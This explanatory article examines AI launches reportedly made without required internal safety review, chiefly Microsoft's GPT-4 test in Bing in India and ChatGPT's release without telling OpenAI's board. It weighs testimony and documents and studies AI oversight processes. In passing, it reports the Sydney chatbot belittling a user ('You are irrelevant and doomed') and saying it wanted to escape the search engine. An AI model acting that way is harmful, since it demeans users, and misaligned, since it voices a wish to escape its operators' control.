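# AI model launches that went ahead without required internal safety review

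## What is an internal launch review, and what counts as bypassing it?

An internal launch review is the safety assessment and decision that an AI developer's own rules require before people outside the development team can use a new model. Developers reserve these reviews mostly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, because they may have capabilities that nobody has measured yet. Reviewers examine safety test results and the product's safeguards, and then someone with authority allows the launch, refuses it or attaches conditions.

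Here, "launch" means the first moment people outside the development team can use a model, so a limited test in one country counts. Companies seldom give a new model to everybody at once. In a policy paper for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft listed gradual release among its safeguards for Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, because a small first audience lets the company fix problems before a larger one meets them. The people in a small trial are ordinary users, even if one could argue that the trial is still testing and not yet a launch. If the point of a review is to protect users, it should come before the trial too.

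Most of the launches that reportedly bypassed a review took place in 2022 and 2023 and involved OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its partner and investor. Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 model in Bing in India, and OpenAI released ChatGPT without notifying its board of directors. There is also a dispute over whether some GPT-4 features and a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, had the required approvals.

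The complaint in these cases is more about procedure than damage. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article from May 2026, reported the court testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on AI safety. She said procedure matters because a developer wants safety processes that it knows people follow reliably. Nobody knows whether a model is dangerous before it is reviewed, so if staff can skip the review of a model that turns out to be harmless, nobody can count on the review when a model is dangerous.

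### Who has a say before a launch

A review panel studies the tests and gives an opinion or a decision. Executives often make the final decision. Lawyers advise on whether a rule applies to a given model, and if they say no review is necessary, one may not happen. A partner company may run the model on its own computers and put it in its own products, so it can launch the model without any action by the developer. The executives answer to a board of directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert on nonprofit organisations, said such a board's job is to oversee the officers, not manage the organisation, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). On that view, a board would not normally approve every product, but it would need to know enough to judge the people who do.

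OpenAI's later rules show how these roles can fit together. Under a framework it published in December 2023, a Preparedness Team evaluates models and a Safety Advisory Group reviews its work. The chief executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. The group sends its reports to the company's leadership and the board at the same time. Leadership decides, but the board can reverse the decision, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by ETV Bharat. In May 2024 OpenAI added a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which oversees major model releases, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments. That September the company made it an independent oversight committee, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

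So the panel that knows most about the tests advises, and cannot stop a launch by itself. That design is defensible, but it means that an objection from the safety panel does not by itself show that a launch broke the rules. OpenAI also wrote all of this down after the disputed launches, so judging them requires looking at an older body.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a joint Microsoft–OpenAI panel that reviewed certain models before release. In its paper for the UK summit, Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021 and presents them as well ahead of any regulation. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was to go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". The latter presumably means use inside another product, such as a search engine.

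Staff prepared written files for the board, which Microsoft calls artefacts, recording how the companies had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Their methods included adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and, where appropriate, evaluations by outsiders. The board's review also covered "capability discovery", the work of finding out what the model can do. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect. A company could therefore truthfully say that a product had been through safety review even if the board had never seen the model.

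Microsoft's description leaves out most of the details needed to settle a dispute. Microsoft doesn't name the board's members or say how many seats each company had. It doesn't explain how the board voted, if it voted, or what happened when Microsoft and OpenAI disagreed. It says the board reviewed models but never quite says the board approved them, so it is unclear whether the DSB could veto a launch. It also gives no thresholds. Microsoft's newer rules give some idea of what such thresholds look like. Its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* lists significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, highly disruptive cyberattacks, and the ability to finish expert-level tasks autonomously. A model that Microsoft rates as a high or critical risk in these areas needs further review and mitigations before deployment. It is unclear whether the 2021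 thresholds were similar.

Microsoft wrote its account of the DSB in October 2023, the year after the India test, for governments that it wanted to reassure. The paper is good evidence that the board existed and of what the companies meant it to do, but weaker evidence of the exact rule in force in late 2022. Microsoft adds that GPT-4 did go through the board's process, but doesn't say when the review took place or which versions and features the reviewers looked at, both of which are in dispute.

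### Five kinds of lapse

People use "skipped safety review" for several different situations. A hypothetical developer called Larch requires a safety panel to approve every model above a certain capability before launch.

1. *No review.* Larch puts a new model on sale in March. The panel never discusses it.
2. *Review after launch.* Larch opens a model to ten thousand people in Portugal on 1 June, and the panel approves it on 20 June. The approval may be perfectly sound, but for nineteen days Larch was relying on a decision that did not exist.
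3. *Launch beyond the scope of approval.* The scope of an approval is the model version, features, users and countries that it covers. Larch's panel approves a text-only model for Canada. Larch then lets the model send emails for its users and treats the old approval as good for the new feature.
4. *False or unsupported exemption.* An exemption is a decision that a particular launch does not need review. A manager at Larch tells the engineers that the legal department has exempted the new model as a minor update. The lawyers said nothing of the sort, or one of them said something like it in a corridor and nobody wrote down the reasons.
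5. *Non-notification.* The panel approves a model in good order, and Larch's board of directors learns of the launch from the newspapers.

Strictly, a bypass is a launch that went ahead without a review decision that the rules required, or before that decision was made. Failing to tell directors about a launch is not necessarily a bypass. If Larch's rules gave the directors no vote on launches, management broke no review rule by not telling them, though the directors might well be angry, since they can hardly oversee launches they don't hear about.

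Exemptions are harder to classify. A launch did not bypass review if someone with the authority to exempt it did so, but it did if the exemption was made up. When nobody recorded the exemption, an outsider often cannot tell which happened. One launch may also involve both a missing review and a false exemption, since the false exemption is a likely explanation for the missing review.

None of the five covers a review that took place but went badly. If Larch's panel gets two days for work that normally takes two weeks and approves the launch, the required decision was still made when it should have been, even if it was not worth much. If the panel advises delay and the chief executive launches anyway, whether that is a bypass depends on whose decision the rule required. Under OpenAI's framework of December 2023 it would not be, because the decision belonged to leadership. Launching over the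 DSB's objection would have been a bypass if the DSB held a veto, but its powers are not public, so whether it held one is an important unknown.

### The trial that produced much of the evidence

Because records of internal reviews are kept internally, outsiders would know far less about these episodes without Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit about a different matter. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI, put $38 million into it in its first years and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He argued that they had betrayed a charity by turning a nonprofit into a money-making business, and that Microsoft had helped them. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that the defendants denied this and said Musk was trying to gain an advantage for xAI, the rival company he launched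 in 2023. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

Launch reviews came up indirectly in the case. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, though he was back within days. Musk's lawyers cited this to argue to the jury that even Altman's own directors did not trust him, and some of the directors' complaints concerned how he handled safety approvals and what he told the board. Much of the relevant testimony is therefore about whether Altman was honest, and neither side had to prove when the DSB met or what it decided.

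Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers before the jurors came in, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to an Associated Press report included in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Witnesses talked about safety anyway.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit for suing, and they did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder (2026). Musk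 said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

No court has ruled on whether any of these launches broke a rule. The verdict did not clear OpenAI and Microsoft on this point. A win for Musk would not have established a bypass either, because the jury would have been deciding whether a charitable trust existed and whether the defendants had breached it.

### Weighing the evidence

Emails, chat messages, minutes and approvals from the time deserve the most weight, because people wrote them before they had a dispute to win. Even these prove only what they contain. *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial* (2026) describes an email exchange from October 2015, used as a trial exhibit, in which Altman proposes a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releases, with himself and Musk as its first two members. The exchange shows that the idea of an internal check on releases is as old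 as OpenAI, but not whether such a board ever met or approved a release.

Next comes sworn testimony from someone who saw or heard the event. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. She testified under penalty of perjury. Her evidence is strongest on what Altman told her, because she was part of that conversation. The lawyers would be better witnesses to what they actually thought.

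Second-hand testimony is weaker, even under oath. Before Altman's dismissal, Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo against him. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of the DSB. OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about that section in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him saying that all the screenshots in it came from Murati, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had thought he knew Altman's position on the matter, but realised in hindsight that he did not. He said second-hand knowledge can be useful but "is an invitation for further investigation".

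On this point, Sutskever's memo records what Murati told him, so being contemporaneous is not enough to earn it the top grade. The screenshots in it may be first-rate evidence, but his summary of them is not. The accusation also appears in Murati's testimony, but that is not independent confirmation, because both versions come from her.

Named interviews rank below sworn testimony, other things being equal. A former director who describes events on the record risks their reputation, and people who were there can contradict the account, but no opposing lawyer cross-examines them. With anonymous reporting, the reader has to trust the journalist's judgement of sources the reader cannot identify. Such reports are often right, and sometimes rest on documents the reporter has seen, in which case the claims should be judged mainly on the documents. Company statements should be ranked alongside these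 other sources. An unsworn denial from a press office and Microsoft's description of its own safety board are both accounts from an interested party.

This order is rough. A clear first-hand interview may be better evidence than vague testimony, and witnesses under oath have interests too. When Sutskever testified, he still held a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

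A lawyer's contention is not evidence, though news reports can make it look like evidence. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. The Mendocino Voice reported that Molo asked Schizer to assume this, and that Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer had not witnessed the events. As an expert, he was giving his opinion of what boards should tolerate if Molo proved his claims.

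## What happened when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India?

In late 2022, Microsoft let some people in India use a version of its Bing search engine that contained GPT-4. OpenAI had not yet released the model, and the DSB, the two companies' joint review panel, had not approved it. Microsoft at first denied that the test used GPT-4 and later admitted it. This is the clearest bypass among the disputed launches because a rule required a review, and Microsoft has reportedly conceded that it launched before the review took place. It is much less clear who decided to go ahead, who at OpenAI knew, and which version of GPT-4 people in India were using.

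### From Sydney to the new Bing

Microsoft was testing a chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India before GPT-4 existed. In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" there in late 2020. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the GPT-4 test probably took place in the last months of that year. Microsoft has not published the test's dates or the number of participants.

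Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that on 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, which the post called "Sidney", was misbehaving. Gupta wrote that it had turned rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. Mollman's Fortune article *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) describes what followed. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta talked of sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and Gupta delusional or paranoid.

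Fortune could not confirm that these replies were genuine, but the date is evidence that they were. In November 2022 hardly anyone outside Microsoft had heard of Sydney, so a hoaxer would have had to invent a name and a personality that both turned up in the American version three months later. The post also appeared a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. People in India were evidently using Microsoft's chatbot before then, although Futurism placed the Indian test shortly after ChatGPT's release.

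The complaint seems to have had no effect. Another forum user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely, and the representative who was supposed to answer questions asked whether the post was about Bing.

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited set of users. Within days, some had conversations much like Gupta's. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published one in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and said it wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft capped the number of exchanges a user could have. Jordi Ribas, a Microsoft vice president responsible for search, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. On 20 February, Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic drew attention to Gupta's three-month-old post. He thought Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia.

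Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services at Microsoft, had said on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later accepted that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft put GPT-4 behind the chatbot at some point in 2022, for at least some users, so many of the months he cited involved an older model under the same name. The lack of complaints about that model shows little about GPT-4.

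Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, offered a different defence, telling Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may well be right, and that is a good argument for small trials. But Microsoft had already run one, and a user had discovered the behaviour and reported it on Microsoft's website.

On 14 March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed the same day that the new Bing had been running on it. Outsiders still had no particular reason to suspect that a review was missing. Microsoft had mentioned only "earlier models" in India, which was accurate for 2020 but did not specify which model the chatbot was running on two years later.

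### How the missing approval came to light

People could learn from forum posts that the chatbot was rude, but not that the test lacked a required approval. That became known only in the summer of 2024, when an insider talked about it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI before resigning, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The newspaper published his claim on 4 June 2024 in Roose's article "OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance". Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed this, telling the newspaper that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

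Microsoft then reversed itself. The best public evidence is a letter of 8 August 2024 to Sam Altman from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan (Senator Warren's office, 2024). They wrote that Microsoft had changed its account after the whistleblower's report and press scrutiny, and referred to its "admission" that an early version of GPT-4 had been in use in India "prior to safety approval". Read literally, this means Microsoft conceded both the model and the missing approval, but the wording is the lawmakers' own. Microsoft may have admitted only that the model was GPT-4, and Warren and Trahan may have taken the missing approval from Kokotajlo's account.

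The sources disagree about the details of the reversal. Madhyamam Online reports that Microsoft confirmed the test only after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. That cannot be right, because Warren and Trahan wrote about the admission twenty months earlier. They also said that Microsoft first denied the secret testing altogether. Madhyamam Online, however, reports that Shaw denied only the use of GPT-4, which is easier to believe because Microsoft had told several reporters about its Indian tests in February 2023 and could hardly deny them afterward.

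Warren and Trahan asked Altman for a list of every time OpenAI's products had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked when a bypass would be allowed, what the DSB's capability threshold was, how the board reached decisions, and who could veto a release or overrule a veto. Good answers would settle much of what is still in dispute, but Microsoft, not OpenAI, had run the test.

Two weeks later, Kokotajlo repeated the charge in a letter urging California's governor and legislative leaders to pass SB 1047, an AI safety bill. He wrote it with William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote that the premature deployment in India was "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures". They were arguing for a law, and they did not explain how they knew what the procedures required or what the board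 had decided. But both had worked at OpenAI, and they signed their names to a specific claim that the company could have contradicted.

They also gave a likely reason the story took so long to come out. They wrote that OpenAI had demanded that departing employees give up the right to criticise it or lose millions of dollars in vested equity. In May 2024, OpenAI told current and former staff that it was voiding those terms, as it later informed a group of senators. Kokotajlo's account appeared in the Times in June 2024.

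In May 2026, Rosie Campbell testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, where his lawyers had called her as a witness. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and was there at the time of the test. She told the jury that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

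Kokotajlo, Saunders and Campbell agree that the launch came before the review, and Microsoft has stopped denying that the model was GPT-4. No public account places any of the three on the DSB, and they may all have heard the story from the same colleagues, so they should not count as three independent witnesses. Microsoft's change of position is stronger evidence, because admitting the use of GPT-4 was against its interest. Together, the three accounts and Microsoft's admission are enough to treat the missing approval as established, though the DSB's own minutes would be better evidence.

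### What OpenAI's directors knew

In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an account of Altman's dismissal from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, an independent OpenAI director in that account learned of the Indian test from an employee, after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. A year later, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker named the director as Tasha McCauley. They wrote, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI #16*, an issue of Zvi's AI newsletter, that an employee pulled McCauley aside as she was leaving and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing.

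If people at OpenAI were already calling the test "the breach", as the employee's wording suggests, they had been discussing it and thought someone had broken a rule. Staff would then have known the rule well enough to recognise a violation. The phrase is better evidence of how people understood the DSB's mandate in 2022 than a description that Microsoft wrote for governments a year later. But it is still only one remembered phrase from a private conversation, and the two published versions may come from the same person.

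The jury also saw parts of McCauley's video deposition on the day Campbell testified. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and said the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony does not mention India. So while Campbell has described the missing review under oath, the account of how the directors found out seems to rest on journalists' interviews.

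The date of the conversation is uncertain. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, puts a related dispute over the approval of GPT-4 features in the winter of 2022. The meeting was probably around then. If so, at least one director knew about the test before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, and the board could still have asked to see the DSB's decision first, though it is unknown whether it did.

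All these accounts imply that Altman knew about the test and said nothing. This is plausible, since an ordinary employee knew, but none of the accounts cites a message or a meeting that shows when he learned of it. If he knew before the meeting, he withheld information the directors plainly needed to judge his management. If he did not, the failure was instead that Microsoft had used OpenAI's most important unreleased product on the public, and staff had learned of it before the chief executive did.

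Business Today's *Inside Sam Altman's OpenAI ouster* (2025) confuses two separate matters when it says that OpenAI released GPT-4 "without full board approval". The DSB had to review the model and was bypassed. No account of the Indian test shows that OpenAI's board of directors also had to approve it, and the directors' complaint was that nobody told them.

### What is still in dispute

Warren and Trahan called the model an early version of GPT-4. Farrow and Marantz called it an early version of ChatGPT, which is probably loose wording for general readers. A model passes through many versions between the end of training and its release, as developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse some requests, so an early version of GPT-4 could have behaved quite differently from the one OpenAI released in March. Nobody has said publicly which version Microsoft used, so it is impossible to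 tell how much safety work had gone into it.

No one has shown that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. The replies sound very similar to those from the February version, which ran on GPT-4, and the post fits the likely dates. But Microsoft had been running Sydney on other models in India, and it may have given the new one to only some users. A chatbot's manner also depends partly on the instructions its makers put before every conversation, and Microsoft could have reused those instructions with different models.

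No published account names the person who authorised the test. Zvi refers only to "someone at Microsoft". It may have been a product manager who set up a routine experiment without knowing that the DSB existed, or a senior executive who knew about the board and decided not to wait. People would judge these two cases very differently, but the available evidence does not distinguish between them. Microsoft has a Responsible AI Council for difficult decisions of this sort, chaired by Scott and the company's president, Brad Smith, but it is not known whether anyone brought the test to the council.

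Madhyamam Online, summarising The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft proceeded anyway. This would shift much of the blame to Microsoft, but the evidence is thin. The same article says that OpenAI's leaders were not told of the test, and OpenAI can hardly have advised against a test that nobody there knew about. Presumably the writer meant that the directors were not told. The claim may also come from confusion with a similar story. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. A general warning about the Bing chatbot is not the same as an objection to testing it in India before the DSB had met.

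The New Yorker quotes Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "It just was kind of completely ignored." He could mean that Microsoft ignored the required review, or that OpenAI ignored the violation once it came out. The second would be the more serious charge, because it would mean that the people responsible for the rule knew someone had broken it and took no action. The magazine also says that Microsoft released the model "without completing a required safety review", which leaves open whether a review was already under way.

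### Harmless model, bad precedent?

Campbell did not think the model tested in India posed a great risk, TechCrunch reported from the trial. She thought the lapse mattered because OpenAI needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

The known facts support her on the risk. The only reported harm is that some users got insulting and upsetting replies. Zvi claims there was a more lasting effect because text about Sydney entered the training data of later models. That may be true of Sydney in general, but the February launch put the chatbot on the front page of The New York Times and would have produced nearly all of that text even without the test in India.

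Someone defending Microsoft could also argue that the test was itself a form of gradual release. On this view, if the model was not dangerous and some faults appear only with real users, the missing approval looks like a paperwork lapse.

Microsoft learned too little from the test for this defence to be convincing. A small trial protects later users only if someone collects the bad results and acts on them. A reviewer might have asked who would read the complaints from India. A post about a threatening chatbot might then have reached an engineer instead of a representative who had never heard of the chatbot. There is no way to know whether the DSB would have asked, but its review was the obvious time to do so. The same chatbot behaviour embarrassed Microsoft three months later.

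Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that such incidents had caused no catastrophe "only because truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". But one lapse with a fairly harmless model does not prove that the same people would be as careless with a dangerous one, since they might take more care when the stakes were obvious. The test's importance as a precedent depends more on what the companies did next. If Microsoft and OpenAI investigated the test, told the directors and changed the rules on access to unreleased models, the episode may have made the process stronger. If Hilton meant that OpenAI let the matter drop, staff at both companies would have learned that launching without the DSB's review carried no penalty.

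### When a partner can launch the model

The DSB belonged to both OpenAI and Microsoft, so Microsoft bypassed a board it belonged to when it tested OpenAI's model. Saunders and Kokotajlo described the test as a violation of OpenAI's procedures, and Warren and Trahan wrote of "OpenAI's safety board", but neither description mentions that the board was also Microsoft's.

OpenAI was poorly placed to prevent this. It develops its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure computers, as Microsoft explained in its paper for the UK summit, so it depended on Microsoft keeping to their agreement. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money. Microsoft invested $10 billion in it in 2023, months after the test, and an executive who wanted that deal would have had an obvious motive not to object to the test in India. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way, but a joint board is a weak check if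 one member depends too heavily on the other to challenge it.

The arrangement also makes it easy for each company to assume that the other is handling the review. Microsoft's staff might assume that OpenAI would not hand over a model before it was ready, and OpenAI's staff might assume that Microsoft would take any product to the DSB before using it on the public. OpenAI could have guarded against this by letting Microsoft's engineers study the model but not connect it to live traffic until the DSB had approved it. It is not publicly known whether the companies had any such control in 2022.

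Microsoft's public descriptions suggest a more orderly process. In the UK paper, the company wrote that experts had worked with OpenAI to test GPT-4 extensively and had then put the Bing application through numerous rounds of testing, all before "our limited release preview", meaning the February 2023 launch. That passage does not mention India, and a reader would naturally conclude that nobody outside the companies had encountered GPT-4 in Bing until the testing was finished. Smith gave a similar impression in February 2023, when he wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the technology's potential harms.

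The experts may have done everything that the paper describes before February, but its account starts too late to cover the test in India. Microsoft also wrote that it updates its safety measurements each time a product changes. Replacing Sydney's older model with GPT-4 was about as big a change as a chatbot can undergo. If the same rules applied in 2022, Microsoft should have taken the new version to the DSB and then to its own reviewers before releasing it to people in India. It may have carried out its own review and thought that sufficient, but it has never said so.

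Semafor's reporter criticized Microsoft at the time for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India or what it had learned there. She considered that disclosure the bare minimum for a company that lists transparency among its AI principles. She did not yet know about GPT-4 or the missing approval.

### The records that would have exposed the test

Both companies must have had relevant records, and anyone who compared them would have found the problem within days. Neither company has described its record-keeping for the test, so which one held which records is partly inference.

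Microsoft would have held Bing's experiment settings, which would show the country, the share of users and the start date chosen for the test. The system normally also records who entered them. The settings might not identify the model, because an engineer could have entered "Sydney", a name that by then covered several models.

Logs of which model version Bing served would fill that gap. Microsoft presumably had these too, since Bing was its product. They should list the time, country and version label for each reply, so the entries for 23 November 2022 could show whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4. But the labels might be Microsoft's own, and then only someone with OpenAI's list of versions could say what they meant.

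Both companies should have records of the model's transfer to Microsoft. OpenAI was already building its models on Azure, so the transfer may have required only a change in permissions. The most important record is therefore the one granting permission, including the model version, the purpose and who at OpenAI approved it. If OpenAI allowed only internal evaluation, Microsoft exceeded its permission by testing the model with live users. If OpenAI allowed experiments with live users, it shared responsibility for the launch, and the reported advice against the test would need explaining.

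Finally, both companies probably had copies of the DSB's agenda and decisions. These would show when GPT-4 first came before the board, in which version, and what the members decided. They would also show whether the board discussed India afterwards, which would help establish what Hilton meant.

The details in this example are invented. Suppose the settings show that a chat experiment started in India on 7 November, and the logs list "S-12" as the model that produced its replies. S-12 appears in OpenAI's records as a version of GPT-4, and the DSB's first decision on GPT-4 is dated 19 January. Together, these records would clearly show the bypass, without relying on what an employee remembers from the end of a meeting.

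Neither company's records alone would reveal that the test had skipped DSB review. Microsoft's would show an experimental model answering questions in India, which is ordinary at a search company, and the people looking at them might not know that the model had reached the DSB's threshold. OpenAI's would show that the DSB had not yet approved GPT-4, which is also ordinary for a model still in testing, and OpenAI could not see Bing's traffic unless Microsoft shared it. The DSB's agenda would not help by itself, because it would not list a test that nobody had submitted.

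Shaw's denial suggests that the problem was practical. He may have deliberately misled the Times. But if he spoke in good faith, a year and a half after the test Microsoft's own spokesman could not get a correct answer about which model the company had been running in India.

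## Did the release of ChatGPT need the approval of OpenAI's board?

The release probably did not need the board's approval. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and three former directors have said that management did not tell the board beforehand. OpenAI's replies have not disputed this. But no published rule required management to get the board's approval for a product release, or even to notify the board of one. On present evidence, management failed to notify the board, which is a real failing but a different one from the test in India. There is hardly any public evidence on whether a safety panel reviewed ChatGPT.

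### What the directors have said

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until she resigned in late 2023. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her telling The TED AI Show, a podcast, in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She gave the launch as an example of Altman withholding information. The South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman* reports that she also accused him of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She made the two complaints separately, which suggests that she did not see the ChatGPT launch as a skipped safety review.

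The jury in Musk's lawsuit watched a former OpenAI director's video deposition on 6 May 2026. She said she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to The Verge's live blog of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things." She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives much the same account.

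Business Insider gave a different account, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, in which Toner first learned of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both accounts could be true if she heard about the question shortly before she saw the screenshots. But Business Insider's account is suspiciously similar to the story of Tasha McCauley and the Indian test, in which an employee also asked a director what the board knew, and the reporter may have combined two answers from a long video. The Twitter account has better support, since two outlets reported it from the deposition and Toner had said the same in 2024. The deposition transcript would show what she said. The difference matters only if the employee asked before the launch, because then at least one director had some warning.

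Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified the same day. She said the "entire board had voiced extreme concern about that whole massive thing happening" without any communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. The subject came up in a board meeting, according to Lopatto, Peters and Field (2026) in *OpenAI*, The Verge's running page on the company. The meeting presumably took place after the launch, since the directors can hardly have objected to a release they had not heard about. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) could suggest that they objected in advance, because it places her remarks in the period when OpenAI was preparing the release.

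Zilis has ties to Musk's side of the case. She works at Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, she has four children with him, and his lawyers represented her. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, mocked her for recalling messages at trial that she had not recalled in her deposition. But Zilis sent Altman a kind text message after his dismissal, and he testified that he thought highly of her. On this point she also agrees with two directors who have no such connection to Musk.

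The other is McCauley, whom a lawyer questioned in a 2025 deposition about six incidents behind Altman's dismissal. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) printed the exchange. She agreed that one incident was his "failure to inform the board prior to ChatGPT's release" and that another was his failure to disclose the GPT-4 test in India "without joint safety board review". The directors' complaint about India therefore rests on sworn testimony as well as on journalists' interviews, though the lawyer chose the wording and McCauley mostly answered yes. The lawyer mentioned a missing review for India, but for ChatGPT he mentioned only that the board wasn't informed. A lawyer building a case against Altman would have had every reason to mention a missing review of ChatGPT too, if he had evidence of one.

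In this testimony, "the board" may not mean every director. OpenAI had nine directors in November 2022, and three of them, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, helped to run the company. Altman must have known about ChatGPT, and the other two probably did. Zilis's "entire board" therefore probably means the six directors who did not work there, who were also best placed to check on the other three.

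### What the bylaws required

A board cannot decide everything, so it keeps certain decisions for itself and delegates the rest to executives. Organisations often list the decisions kept by the board in a schedule of reserved matters. Mergers, large loans and executives' pay are typical entries. The schedule can also include product launches, and its wording determines whether the board must approve every launch or, for example, only receive a week's notice.

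The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, give the board all the corporation's powers, which it can exercise directly or delegate under its "ultimate direction". The president, who is also the chief executive, runs the business "subject to control of the Board". The bylaws specifically require the board to approve the top executives' pay and keep ultimate control of grants, and the directors, who are also the corporation's only members, vote on selling substantially all its assets or dissolving it. The bylaws' articles on the board, its committees and its officers don't mention the release of a product or a model. OpenAI described itself in the same filing as a scientific research organisation, so whoever drafted these rules probably wasn't thinking about product launches.

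OpenAI must have changed its bylaws before ChatGPT, because the 2017 version allows no more than seven directors. By 2022 the nonprofit also controlled a for-profit arm, whose governing agreement could have contained its own list of reserved decisions. The board could also have passed a resolution on releases at any meeting. No such clause or resolution is public. OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of principles, sets no procedure for approving products. The board did vote on some large matters. Lopatto and colleagues reported that documents read into the trial record showed it had approved the 2018 agreement that created the for-profit. But boards are much more likely to vote on founding a company than on releasing a chatbot.

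The 2017 rules also make it very unlikely that the board approved ChatGPT without these three directors knowing. Every director had to receive notice of a special meeting, at least 48 hours ahead if it came by email or telephone. Without a meeting, the board could act only if every director consented in writing. The board could have handed the decision to a committee, even one with a single member, but a majority of the directors would have had to vote to create it, and no witness has mentioned one. Unless OpenAI had loosened these rules by 2022, the board did not approve the launch, though it remains uncertain whether the launch needed its approval.

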